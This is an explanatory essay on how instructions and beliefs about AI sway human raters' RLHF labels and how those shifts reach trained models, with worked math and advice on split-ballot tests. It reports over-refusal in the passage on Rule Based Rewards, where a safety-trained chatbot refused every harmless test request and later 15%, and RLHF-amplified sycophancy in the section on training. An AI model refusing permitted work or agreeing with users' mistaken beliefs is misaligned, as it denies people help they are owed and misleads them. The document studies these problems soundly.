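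*Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) shows how such a shared penalty can arise. When readers were told truthfully who had written each synopsis, they rated the AI's lower, and their ratings of the human ones barely changed. Readers who were told that AI had written every synopsis, when people had written half of them, rated both kinds lower for readability and understandability.

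People may not apply the penalty unless they have a human alternative in mind. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed that some profiles were AI-written and others human-written. According to the paper, people also find unlabeled items more credible when only some items carry a warning, even after an explanation of how the labeling works.

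The effect of the belief doesn't cancel out if it lowers one answer's score more than the other's. The experiments on empathy suggest that this will happen when one reply offers feeling and the other offers information. Suppose that if raters thought people had written both replies, the consoling reply about the missed funeral would score 0.5 higher than the list of flights, and 62% of raters would choose it. If believing that an AI wrote both lowers the consoling reply's score by 0.7 and the list's by 0.2, the lead disappears. A reward model trained on these choices would score consolation lower, even though every rater knew that both replies came from an AI.

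This may be the right lesson, because the people who use the chatbot will also know they are talking to an AI. A rater who forgets this could overestimate how much comfort those users will get.

Source labels matter most in datasets that mix human and AI text. For example, OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers for InstructGPT, and a requester who asks raters to compare such answers with a model's has recreated Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Raters who see no labels will still guess the source, and their guesses may be no better than chance. Labels such as "new model" and "old model" can also distinguish two AI answers, and raters may then favor the one they think the requester built.

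### The AI's motives and who receives its earnings

A rater who knows an AI wrote an answer may still wonder what the AI is trying to do. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* describes an experiment that led people to believe an algorithm had a caring motive, a manipulative one or none. This appears to be a 2023 study by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, in which people talked to a chatbot offering mental health support. Those who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, although the researchers had changed only the description.

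Such a description may affect labels by changing how a rater reads a given reply. A compliment may sound like flattery, for example. In a live conversation, the description may also change what the rater writes, and so how the chatbot replies. A requester can separate these two effects by having a second group of raters judge the finished conversations under a different description.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, classified the instructions of 160 earlier studies of cooperation with machines and found that 132 didn't tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. To test whether this mattered, they ran an experiment with 1,198 people. Each participant read one description of their partner and made 30 choices between two ways of splitting money, one of which was better for the participant.

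| Partner and who received its earnings | Sharing |
|---|---|
| Another person, who kept them | 29.9% |
| A machine, with earnings going to another participant | 24.3% |
| A machine, with earnings going to its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information about earnings | 14.5% |
| A machine that kept its earnings | 13.4% |
| A machine, with earnings going to nobody | 9.4% |

Participants shared much more when a person stood to gain. Those who weren't told who received the machine's earnings behaved almost exactly like those who read that the machine kept them (p = 0.984). Leaving out this information therefore affected behavior, since participants acted as if no person would lose out. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude from survey answers that people form beliefs about who benefits in a self-serving way, which makes it easier to keep the money.

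People may also favor text labeled as human-written because a harsh score could hurt a writer but not a model. Balagopalan and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why people were lenient when judging whether someone had broken a rule. An experiment could test this explanation by telling some raters that the human writer's pay depends on the score and telling others that it doesn't.

Knowing that a person receives the money doesn't entirely remove the difference in how people treat AI and human players. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had people play economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player, who still received the winnings. People trusted the other player 74% of the time when that player made the decision and 62% when ChatGPT did. When they didn't know which was deciding,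 they behaved much as they did with a person, even though they expected others to hand over decisions to ChatGPT.

### Raters who like AI and raters who doubt it

General attitudes to AI could matter even more than labels, because raters bring them to every project. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* on a task with correct answers, asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. Each screen proposed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the proposals themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

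Raters who were less fond of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. A bonus for the most accurate raters made no clear difference, and it didn't matter whether the first three proposals were all right or all wrong. Three examples were apparently too few to change how much raters trusted the AI on the remaining seven tables.

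The link between attitudes and accuracy is a correlation. Skeptical raters may differ in other ways, such as being more careful with numbers, and making an enthusiast more skeptical might not improve their work. The researchers also have attitude scores for only 1,230 raters. They surveyed 3,187 people a week before the task, but too few came back, so they filled more than half of the places with people who had never taken the survey.

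The advantage of skepticism also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on seven tables, and the AI's proposal was wrong for four of them. Suppose a skeptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 10%. If four in seven proposals are wrong, the skeptic is right 74% of the time and the enthusiast 73%. If only one in ten is wrong, the skeptic is right 79% of the time and the enthusiast 87%. A requester with a very reliable AI could therefore lose accuracy by choosing skeptics, unless missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct figure.

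Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one. Raters may be less skeptical than the public, because they choose to do this work. In *Bias in the Loop*, the raters who joined through the ordinary route and had no attitude scores accepted wrong figures about as often as the surveyed raters who liked AI.

Telling raters that a suggestion comes from AI may have little effect if they already assume it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had people tag quotes from community conversations with the help of a model's suggestions. Some saw the heading "Suggested tags" and others "Suggested tags from AI", but both groups rated the suggestions about equally helpful. The suggestions themselves clearly influenced raters, who adopted many of them and whose tags moved toward the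 model's.

### What changes as models improve

Many of these experiments used AI that is now obsolete. Zhu and colleagues' texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model, and the newest studies in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis date from 2023. The bias measured in the meta-analysis had already shrunk, from an average of 0.42 standard deviations in studies from 2015 to 2019 to 0.12 from 2020 on. By then it was about zero for what people thought about the AI, but still 0.17 for how they felt about it. Later studies also covered different products and tasks, so better AI may explain only some of the decline.

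If raters mark down AI text because they expect mistakes, the penalty should fade as they see fewer of them. A penalty for lack of effort or feeling should last longer, because a better model still writes a condolence note in seconds. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies based on the related idea that people's preference between AI and humans depends on how capable the AI seems and how much personal attention they think a task needs. Progress in AI improves its capability but doesn't directly change how much personal attention people think a task needs.

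High expectations can also lower ratings. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) described the same kind of assistant through metaphors that suggested low or high competence, such as a toddler or a trained professional. People secretly played the assistant, so it performed at a human level under every description. Users evaluated it more favorably when the metaphor had led them to expect less. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found instead that ratings rose with expectations. The results may differ because users corrected their expectations only when the assistant's performance was easy to see. A requester therefore can't assume that praising a model will raise its ratings.

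People who expect an AI to help them can believe it did even when they had no help. In a 2022 experiment by Thomas Kosch and colleagues, people solved word puzzles while believing that an adaptive AI was supporting them, though none was. They expected to do better with the AI and afterward still thought they had. Raters who judge a tool by how much it helped them could make the same mistake with any model. A requester who wants to know whether a coding assistant saves time should therefore measure the time.

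Recent work also suggests that how an AI behaves can matter more than whether it is labeled as an AI. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, paired people with language-model agents in a game where each player could cooperate or gain by betraying the other. The players exchanged messages first, and the people knew whether their partner was a machine. They cooperated with agents designed to balance both players' interests about as often as other participants cooperated with humans. They cooperated significantly less often with agents that always cooperated, perhaps because they thought they could safely exploit them.

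## How a change in judgments reaches the trained model

A project's stated purpose, a rater's belief about what AI can do, or a label saying where an answer came from can change the rater's choice, but the reward model receives only the two answers and the choice. Whether a framing effect reaches the trained model therefore depends on how it changes the rater's judgment of one answer relative to the other.

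### A term for the description

Let q be the score that an answer would earn for its quality alone, f the amount it has of some feature, such as caution, and w the weight that the task description leads raters to put on that feature. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

P(A preferred to B) = logistic((q_A − q_B) + w × (f_A − f_B)).

A framing effect that raises both answers' scores equally cancels out of this formula, just as a shared penalty for AI authorship does. For example, calling the assistant "state-of-the-art" might make raters more generous to both answers without changing which one they choose. An effect tied to a particular feature does not cancel out when one answer has more of that feature than the other.

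Suppose a user asks whether three-day-old rice is safe to eat. Answer A says it's probably fine if it was refrigerated quickly, and answer B says to throw it away. Under a plain description, the weight on caution, w, is 0 and A leads on quality by 0.4, so 60% of raters choose A. A second description adds, "Remember that people will act on this advice," which raises w to 0.8. If B has one unit of caution and A has none, the difference becomes 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's share falls to 40%. The extra sentence would not change the shares for two equally cautious answers.

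Absolute scores don't have this protection against a general lift. Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 100, and praise for the assistant adds 10 points to every score in one batch. An answer that would have scored 65 now gets 75, and beats an answer that scored 70 in a batch without the praise. This does little harm if the batches cover different questions, since the policy only has to choose between answers to the same question. But if the praised batch came mostly from a newer, wordier model, the reward model may learn to add 10 points for wordiness. Subtracting each batch's average score would remove the lift, but also any real difference in average quality between the batches.

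### Two descriptions in one dataset

If a requester collects half of the labels on the rice answers under each description, raters choose A in 50% of the comparisons. The reward model learns to score the two answers equally, although neither group of raters considers them equally good.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information "hidden context", which includes anything that affects the choice but that the reward model doesn't receive. They prove that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count (named after a voting rule), which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives.

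A Borda count doesn't account for how much each win mattered to the rater. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users, most of whom have high incomes and don't want to read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. The mention is worth 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons if everyone picks the answer they value more, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

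Absolute scores do better here. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on scores converges to the average value across contexts, which is 1.2 in this case, and that no method can always recover the order of those averages from comparisons alone. But scores also keep any lift that both answers share, which comparisons remove. A requester choosing between the two formats has to decide whether keeping that lift is worse than possibly losing how strongly people feel.

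The Borda result means that each task description counts in proportion to the number of labels collected under it. If 80% of the labels on the rice answers come from the plain description, A wins 56% of comparisons and the reward model prefers it. If 80% come from the other description, A wins 44%. When a requester rewrites the instructions partway through a project, the timing of the rewrite may therefore determine which answer wins.

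Recording which description each rater read would let the requester estimate the two differences separately, as 0.4 and −0.4, and see that the second description puts 0.8 more weight on caution than the plain one. It wouldn't show which difference is closer to the truth, because the choices show only the gap between the two weights, and the plain description may also put some weight on caution, or on boldness.

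### How training enlarges the shift

The last stage of RLHF can turn a modest lean in the labels into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how this happens when raters favor answers that agree with the user's mistaken beliefs. They start from a standard result for the ideal trained policy:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / λ).

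Here r is the answer's reward score and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The table shows the formula's results for a model that gave the two rice answers equally often before training.

| Penalty λ | Gives answer A after plain labels | After labels that favor caution | After an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 50% |
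| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 50% |

With a penalty of 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split. With a penalty of 0.2, a 20-percentage-point gap between the two groups of raters becomes a 76-point gap between the two trained models.

Even a small shift can matter if it recurs across many prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which a shared bias moves raters' preference from 50% to 53%, which changes the reward difference by only 0.12. With a penalty of 0.1, that would move the policy from an even split to 77%. These figures illustrate the ideal policy, which real training only approximates, and were not measured on a working system.

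The size of the change also depends on what the model did before training, and framing effects should be largest where it gave the cautious answer about half the time. An extra weight of 0.8 on caution, at a penalty of 1, multiplies the odds of the cautious answer by about 2.2. That would raise its frequency from 50% to 69%, but from 1% to only about 2%.

The kind of answer that raters choose more often may not be the kind that the reward model scores higher. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry formula fits raters' choices, the average reward gap between two kinds of answer depends on the average log-odds across pairs that contain one of each. If raters choose the cautious answer 60% of the time on nine such pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, they choose it in 54% of all comparisons. Yet the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), because raters reject the cautious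 answer so strongly on the tenth pair. The reward model would therefore score cautious answers a little lower on average.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether a reward that favors agreeing with the user predicts a model's behavior. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. Choosing from more answers made the model agree more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the others. This is good evidence that the reward affects behavior, but it can't show how much of the reward's bias toward agreement came from raters'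 instructions.

A developer who knew which feature a task description favored could subtract that feature's weight from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps the trained model from agreeing with mistaken users more often than the original model did. Such a penalty requires a reliable way to detect the feature, and for a feature like caution, the original model's rate may be no better a target than the rate raters prefer.

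### Swapping labels on purpose

To find out how many labels have to change before a reward model gets worse, Wu swapped the winner and loser in some of the 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's published feedback data. He trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

For a model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, while for one with 2 billion it halved at 32.6%. But swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which few requesters would notice.

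A smaller score gap isn't necessarily harmful. If every score difference halves, the answers keep their order, and the policy behaves as if the penalty λ had doubled. Changes in which answer scores higher are more worrying. The table shows how often the smaller model ranked answers differently from a model trained on the original labels.

| Labels swapped | Test pairs with a changed preference |
|---|---|
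| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs. Still, reversing the labels on the closest pairs did nearly as much damage as making half of all the labels wrong. This is somewhat surprising, since reversing a clear preference teaches the model something more obviously false. It also makes the effect of task descriptions more worrying, because a new description should change the most choices among close pairs.

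Wu then used the altered reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels he had swapped, the less the selection helped. With 50% swapped, selection was no better than picking at random, yet even that reward model gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from. Because the judge was itself a reward model, the experiment measures how far the others diverged from it, not whether people would like the answers less.

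Randomly swapping labels only approximates framing effects. Random swaps move every pair closer to an even split, but the preferred answer still wins as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. If 73% of raters prefer an answer and a tenth of the labels are swapped, its share falls to about 68%. A task description that favors caution can reverse the result, for example by cutting the share of raters who prefer the less cautious answer from 60% to 40%. It also shifts judgments in the same direction on every pair where one answer is more cautious, so a reward model can learn the pattern, which random swaps lack.

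Swapping the labels on close pairs is more like a change in raters' judgments, but it reverses every label on those pairs, whatever the answers are like. In the rice example, a shift from 60% to 40% changes the choice of only one rater in five. Wu's percentages therefore can't serve as a safe limit, such as "up to 16% of labels may be affected."

### Why raters can still agree

Requesters often judge labels by how well raters agree, but agreement is a poor way to detect a slant that all the raters share. Two raters who choose independently agree on the rice answers 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) under both the plain description and the one that favors caution, even though the majority prefers a different answer under each.

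A stronger slant can raise agreement. If the description gave caution a weight of 2.4, the difference would be −2, only 12% of raters would choose A, and two raters would agree 79% of the time. A requester who saw agreement rise from 52% to 79% after rewriting the instructions could not tell from those figures alone whether the new wording had cleared up a confusion or only strengthened the slant. They might conclude that the labels had improved in either case.

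Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula from survey statistics, in which raters work in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ:

effective number of raters = actual number / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent raters is about 48. The 0.1 is an assumption, since no one has measured this correlation for RLHF raters. If every group reads the same task description, the description's effect won't appear as a correlation, because there is no group without it to compare.

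AI models that label data also give consistent labels when a task is repeated, but less consistent ones when its design changes. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language under 12 task designs, three times each. The designs varied the order of the questions, whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also had to state its confidence. When a model repeated the same design, its labels agreed almost perfectly (a median kappa of 0.91). When only the design changed, the median fell to 0.76.

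Reiter and colleagues also reanalyzed the human labels that Kern and colleagues had collected for the same tweets with five screen layouts. The share of tweets labeled hateful or offensive varied less between layouts for people (a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points) than between designs for the models (nearly 6). The definitions stayed the same throughout, so these numbers reflect changes in the form of the task. Changing its stated purpose could have a larger or smaller effect. Still, requesters who replace people with AI raters to get more consistent labels may find that the labels depend no less on how the task is set up.

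### Models trained under different instructions

A direct test of the whole chain would be to collect labels on the same pairs under two descriptions, train a chatbot on each set, and compare the chatbots. No such experiment seems to have been published, though several are similar in some respects. For example, Kern and colleagues trained separate models on labels from different screen layouts, but those models only classified tweets.

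Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how changing the question affected the trained policy in the delivery game. In the version with random tunnels, labels from the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" led to nearly optimal driving more often than labels from the neutral question. The question about better decision-making helped only when the training sets were large. With only ten people per question, these improvements could be due to chance, as could those in the game without tunnels.

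In an experiment with language data, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness labels, another on its harmlessness labels, and a third on both. They tested the models on ordinary requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful reply to an ordinary request |
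|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on harmlessness labels almost never gave a harmful answer the higher score, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model scored in between on both tests, roughly as the mixture formula would suggest. These large differences can't be attributed to the instructions alone. The two tasks also used different conversations, since raters in the harmlessness task were trying to provoke bad behavior.

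The researchers also trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, to capture disagreement caused by hidden context. In one version, the share of variation that the text explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two together. The lower combined figure indicated that the data mixed two standards, even though the model had no information about which label came from which task. Ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4% in the best case, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. This method needs both standards to be present in the data, so it can't detect a slant in a description that every rater read.

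OpenAI's experience suggests that even good instructions to raters can fail to shape the model as intended. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that some raters, when ranking replies to people at risk of self-harm, favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country. Mu and colleagues blame problems like this on instructions that leave gaps, which raters fill with their own assumptions.

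They then collected safety labels from experienced raters with detailed guidelines, and the first chatbot they trained on those labels refused every request in the test set that it should have answered. The dataset had too few comparisons in which a refusal of a harmless request ranked low. The raters may have followed their instructions perfectly, but in the extended formula, a rule against needless refusals can reach the reward model only through pairs where one answer refuses and the other doesn't.

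After the researchers fixed the data, the chatbot still refused about 15% of harmless requests in a human evaluation, although safety labels made up only about 1% of the comparisons. A chatbot trained without safety data refused 2%. For a third version, an AI model checked answers against written rules during training, and the result was added to the reward. This version refused 3% but produced slightly more unsafe answers than the one trained on human safety labels. Writing the rules into the reward removes one step where they can be misapplied or left out, but someone still has to choose them.

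The features that people reward vary widely across existing datasets. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that Reddit users prefer jokes and informality, while raters in Anthropic's data and in PRISM mark them down. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that raters in PRISM and another dataset, MultiPref, favored polite answers, while users of a public chatbot arena were indifferent to politeness. The datasets differ in their people, questions and models as well as their task descriptions, so it is unclear how much of this variation comes from what raters were told.

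Movva et al. also ran something closer to a controlled test. LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. When the researchers relabeled the harmful examples and trained on the result, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance. Only the labels changed, not the answers, as would happen under a new task description. But the researchers chose which labels to correct, whereas a new description would change only some raters' choices and would probably affect other examples too.

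## Testing a task description and deciding what to tell raters

A requester can measure how a task description changes labels before training a model on them. The standard method is a split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen groups of raters get different wordings of the same task. Kern and colleagues used this design to compare screen layouts, and requesters can use it to test any part of a task description.

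### A split-ballot test inside a labeling project

Suppose a company is considering adding "The assistant will learn from your choices" to its instructions for raters. It could randomly assign each rater to instructions with or without the sentence, then have both groups judge the same pairs of answers during the same weeks, with the same rules and pay. If the company instead added the sentence for everyone in March, it couldn't separate the sentence's effect from that of new prompts or a newer model introduced that month.

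The staff who answer raters' questions shouldn't know which version a rater has read, because their expectations could create a difference in the ratings. Each rater should also see only one version, because a rater who has read both can guess what the company is comparing.

Before collecting any labels, the company should write down which answer in each pair it expects raters to choose more often because of the sentence. If the sentence makes raters more cautious, and the cautious answer appears as A half the time and as B half the time, the share of raters choosing A may not change. The company will see the change if it counts how often raters choose the cautious answer.

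After the last comparison, raters answer an open question about what they think the company hoped to find, and then a manipulation check that asks what the company will use their choices for. Asking either question earlier would draw attention to the sentence. If most raters can't recall it, a finding of no difference may only mean that they overlooked it. If many guess that the company wants cautious answers, part of any difference may come from a wish to please. The company can put bounds on that part by telling one additional group that it expects more caution and another that it expects less.

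The company should still analyze everyone it assigned, including raters who fail the check. Raters who remember the sentence are probably more careful readers than average. If the company compared only those raters with the whole control group, it would mix the effect of the sentence with the effect of careful reading.

To find out which version produces better labels, the company needs to compare both sets with something else, such as the judgments of experts who have checked the facts, because even a clear difference between the sets doesn't show which is better.

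### How many raters the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing an answer in the two groups. If the new sentence lowers that share from 60% to 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 judgments per group.

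Judgments from the same rater aren't independent, because a cautious person tends to be cautious throughout. The correction that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to raters who share working conditions also works for judgments from the same rater. With 50 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the correction multiplies the number of judgments needed by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each group then needs about 5,280 judgments, from 106 raters.

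| Judgments per rater | Raters per group | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 222 | about 2,220 |
| 50 | 106 | about 5,280 |
| 200 | 84 | about 16,750 |

Hiring more raters to do less work each therefore takes far fewer labels than giving a small team more work. With a correlation of 0.05, each group would need at least 77 raters, however many judgments each rater made. That correlation is an assumption, so a pilot should measure it. If it were 0.10, a test with 50 judgments per rater would need 181 raters per group.

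At a dollar each, the judgments in the middle row would cost more than $10,000 for both groups together. Detecting a change half as large, from 60% to 57.5%, takes about four times as many judgments. Anyone reporting that a test found no difference should include the margin of error. With 106 raters per group, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a real shift of two points.

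### Looking for traces in a finished model

An outsider who has only the finished model can't run a split-ballot test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that looks for traces of one influence, the strain on raters who work with distressing material for long periods. They report no results from it.

They hypothesize that raters under strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort, validate the user's feelings unconditionally, and put off practical advice. A model trained on those raters' labels should reply this way to someone who is grieving or lonely, but not to someone who asks a factual question. They assume that if a developer had simply aimed for a warmer tone, warmth would rise about equally everywhere.

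The audit uses 200 prompts: 50 about trauma, 50 about loneliness, 50 neutral ones, and 50 where a model might either refuse or offer support. Each model answers every prompt at least five times, and software measures features of the replies. One measure is (V + 1) / (R + 1), where V is the number of sentences that affirm the user's feelings and R is the number that suggest coping strategies or other help. A reply with five affirming sentences and one that suggests a counselor scores 6 / 2 = 3.

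The planned pilot compares three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, to check whether the measures are reliable and can distinguish between kinds of prompt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that even a strong result wouldn't show that strained raters were the cause. The assumption about warmth is also doubtful, because a developer who wanted a kind assistant would probably want it to be kindest to grieving people.

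Companies with records of individual raters could test the hypothesis more directly by checking whether raters' choices drift during a session as distressing prompts accumulate. Another suggested check is to look for sudden changes in their choices when a company updates its rules. The second check would work for any task description, but rule changes often coincide with new prompts or models, so a randomized test is more convincing.

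### What the raters are for

If a requester leaves a sentence out of the description, raters will assume something in its place, so the omission isn't neutral. Whether to include the sentence has to depend on what raters are supposed to contribute. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time for. They may give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

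The examples and wordings in the table are Coyne's.

| Role | Suitable task | Wording that suggests the role | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | See whether knowledgeable raters agree |
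| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Check that the raters represent the community |
| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Check that the raters represent the public |

Raters who stand in for the designers need the fullest description, with detailed rules, worked examples and the reasons behind them, because they are trying to predict what the designers would choose. The InstructGPT paper describes its own project this way: "we are aligning to our preferences".

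Raters who give evidence about a fact need to know anything that bears on it, such as whether the assistant can look up live fares, but not which answer the company would like. If the requester wants to learn a community's views, worked examples can do harm by giving raters the answer in advance. Raters with authority to decide for the public need to know what their decision will do, because they can't decide properly without knowing that they are deciding.

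Mixing these roles can undermine a project. For example, a company might invite raters to judge for themselves what is harmful, then drop those who disagree with its own labels. Coyne finds a milder conflict in Anthropic's 2022 project, which let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit but discussed hard cases with them on Slack. OpenAI's instructions asked contractors to ensure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not make clear whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. Coyne suggests that such ambiguity may partly explain why raters often disagree.

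Coyne didn't test whether the sample wordings lead raters to take on the intended roles, and calls for experiments on how instructions affect the way raters approach the task. Existing evidence is mixed. Asking about "anyone" instead of "you" changed many answers in Sap and colleagues' study of offensive tweets, but in Röttger and colleagues' study, an impersonal question without detailed guidelines made little difference to how much raters agreed. A short cue about the rater's role may therefore have little effect without detailed guidelines.

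The wording of a task description can't give raters the authority to speak for the public, either. Forty contractors whom a company chose because they agreed with its researchers don't represent the public, even if the instructions call them representatives.

One answer can raise several kinds of question, so Coyne recommends labeling each quality separately. For an answer about medication, clinicians could judge the dose, trained raters could apply the company's rules on tone, and a representative panel could decide whether the assistant should give such advice at all. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

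### Whether to state the purpose

The main argument for telling raters what their labels are for is that they will otherwise guess, and their guesses may differ. Knowing the purpose also helps them apply vague rules, such as choosing the more helpful answer. And raters have an interest in knowing what their work contributes to, especially if they might object to it.

One reason not to tell raters the purpose of a task is that it can change the judgment the requester wanted to collect, as it did in the ultimatum games. It can also reveal the result the company hopes for.

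Requesters can avoid part of this conflict by telling raters the purpose of the task but not the hoped-for result, which raters rarely need to know. For example, they can say "We are comparing two assistants" instead of "We are checking that our new assistant is safer", which also tells raters which assistant should win.

How much more to tell raters depends on their role. Raters with authority have to know the purpose, and knowing it usually helps those who are extending the designers' judgment. Raters who check a medication dose need to know it least, because the correct dose is the same however the label is used. For them, a general statement such as "Your answers will help us develop and test AI systems" may be enough. Using the same statement when collecting training and evaluation labels also keeps the company from training a model to one standard and testing it against another. But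 some raters will still wonder whether their labels are for training or evaluation.

### Remedies and what they cost

Hiding the source of each answer is an easy way to keep raters from favoring one writer or company, but it works imperfectly because raters may recognize a model's style or find its name in a reply. It can also remove relevant information, for example when raters judge messages meant to comfort users who will know that a chatbot wrote them. In that case it is better to tell raters that AI wrote both replies without saying which model wrote each.

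To correct raters' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability, a requester can show them samples of its behavior. Dandekar and colleagues found that even simple interventions, such as their driving videos, can change those beliefs. But the samples have to be representative. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes an experiment in which people read that an AI was 85% accurate and then saw practice cases that the researchers had picked to match that figure. The AI's true accuracy was 70.8% on the full set of training cases, and only 58.3% on the predictions people saw in the main task.

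A small random sample can also mislead raters. If an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks, about one in eight random samples of ten tasks will contain six successes or fewer. Raters should therefore also see a success rate measured over several hundred tasks. The requester has to repeat this work for each new version of the agent, and raters need time to read the results.

Training raters can change their judgments more than rewording the question does, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found with partial return. But raters have to be paid for the training time, and some will fail or leave. Training also makes raters more alike, which is useful when they are applying the designers' judgment to more cases but loses information when the requester wants to know how opinions differ.

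Recording the task description takes little work. A team can store the version of the instructions, the examples the rater saw, and the date with each label. The record should include answers that staff gave in a project chat room, since those are also part of what raters know about the task. Even if every rater read the same version, someone can use the record to repeat the task later with a different one.

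Publishing the description lets outsiders do this too. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because it determines which outputs a system may produce. Developers' instructions set in advance how raters interpret good behavior, so the labels reflect a constrained view of what people want. The researchers call for much more transparency, especially about how developers select and instruct raters.

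Companies have some reasons to keep their instructions secret. Competitors could copy rules that were expensive to develop, and people who want harmful answers might use the examples to find the limits. Publishing instructions during a split-ballot test could also reveal the test's aim to the raters. These are good reasons to delay publication or leave out certain examples, but they don't justify hiding the basic question or which criterion takes priority when two conflict.

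### Informing, steering and deceiving

Any remedy that works will change some labels, so a change alone doesn't show that the requester manipulated raters. A better test is whether a statement is true, bears on the question, and is one the requester would keep if it pushed labels the other way. A measured success rate passes if the requester would report it whether it was 40% or 80%. A requester that mentions crashes only when it wants more cautious labels is steering raters.

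Steering raters can be legitimate when it is done openly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, try to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. A company may likewise tell raters to put accuracy before style, as long as it describes the labels as applications of its policy. It misleads the public if it presents the trained model as a reflection of what people independently prefer. Coyne warns that responsibility for harmful outputs may then appear to shift to the raters, even though the developers kept control.

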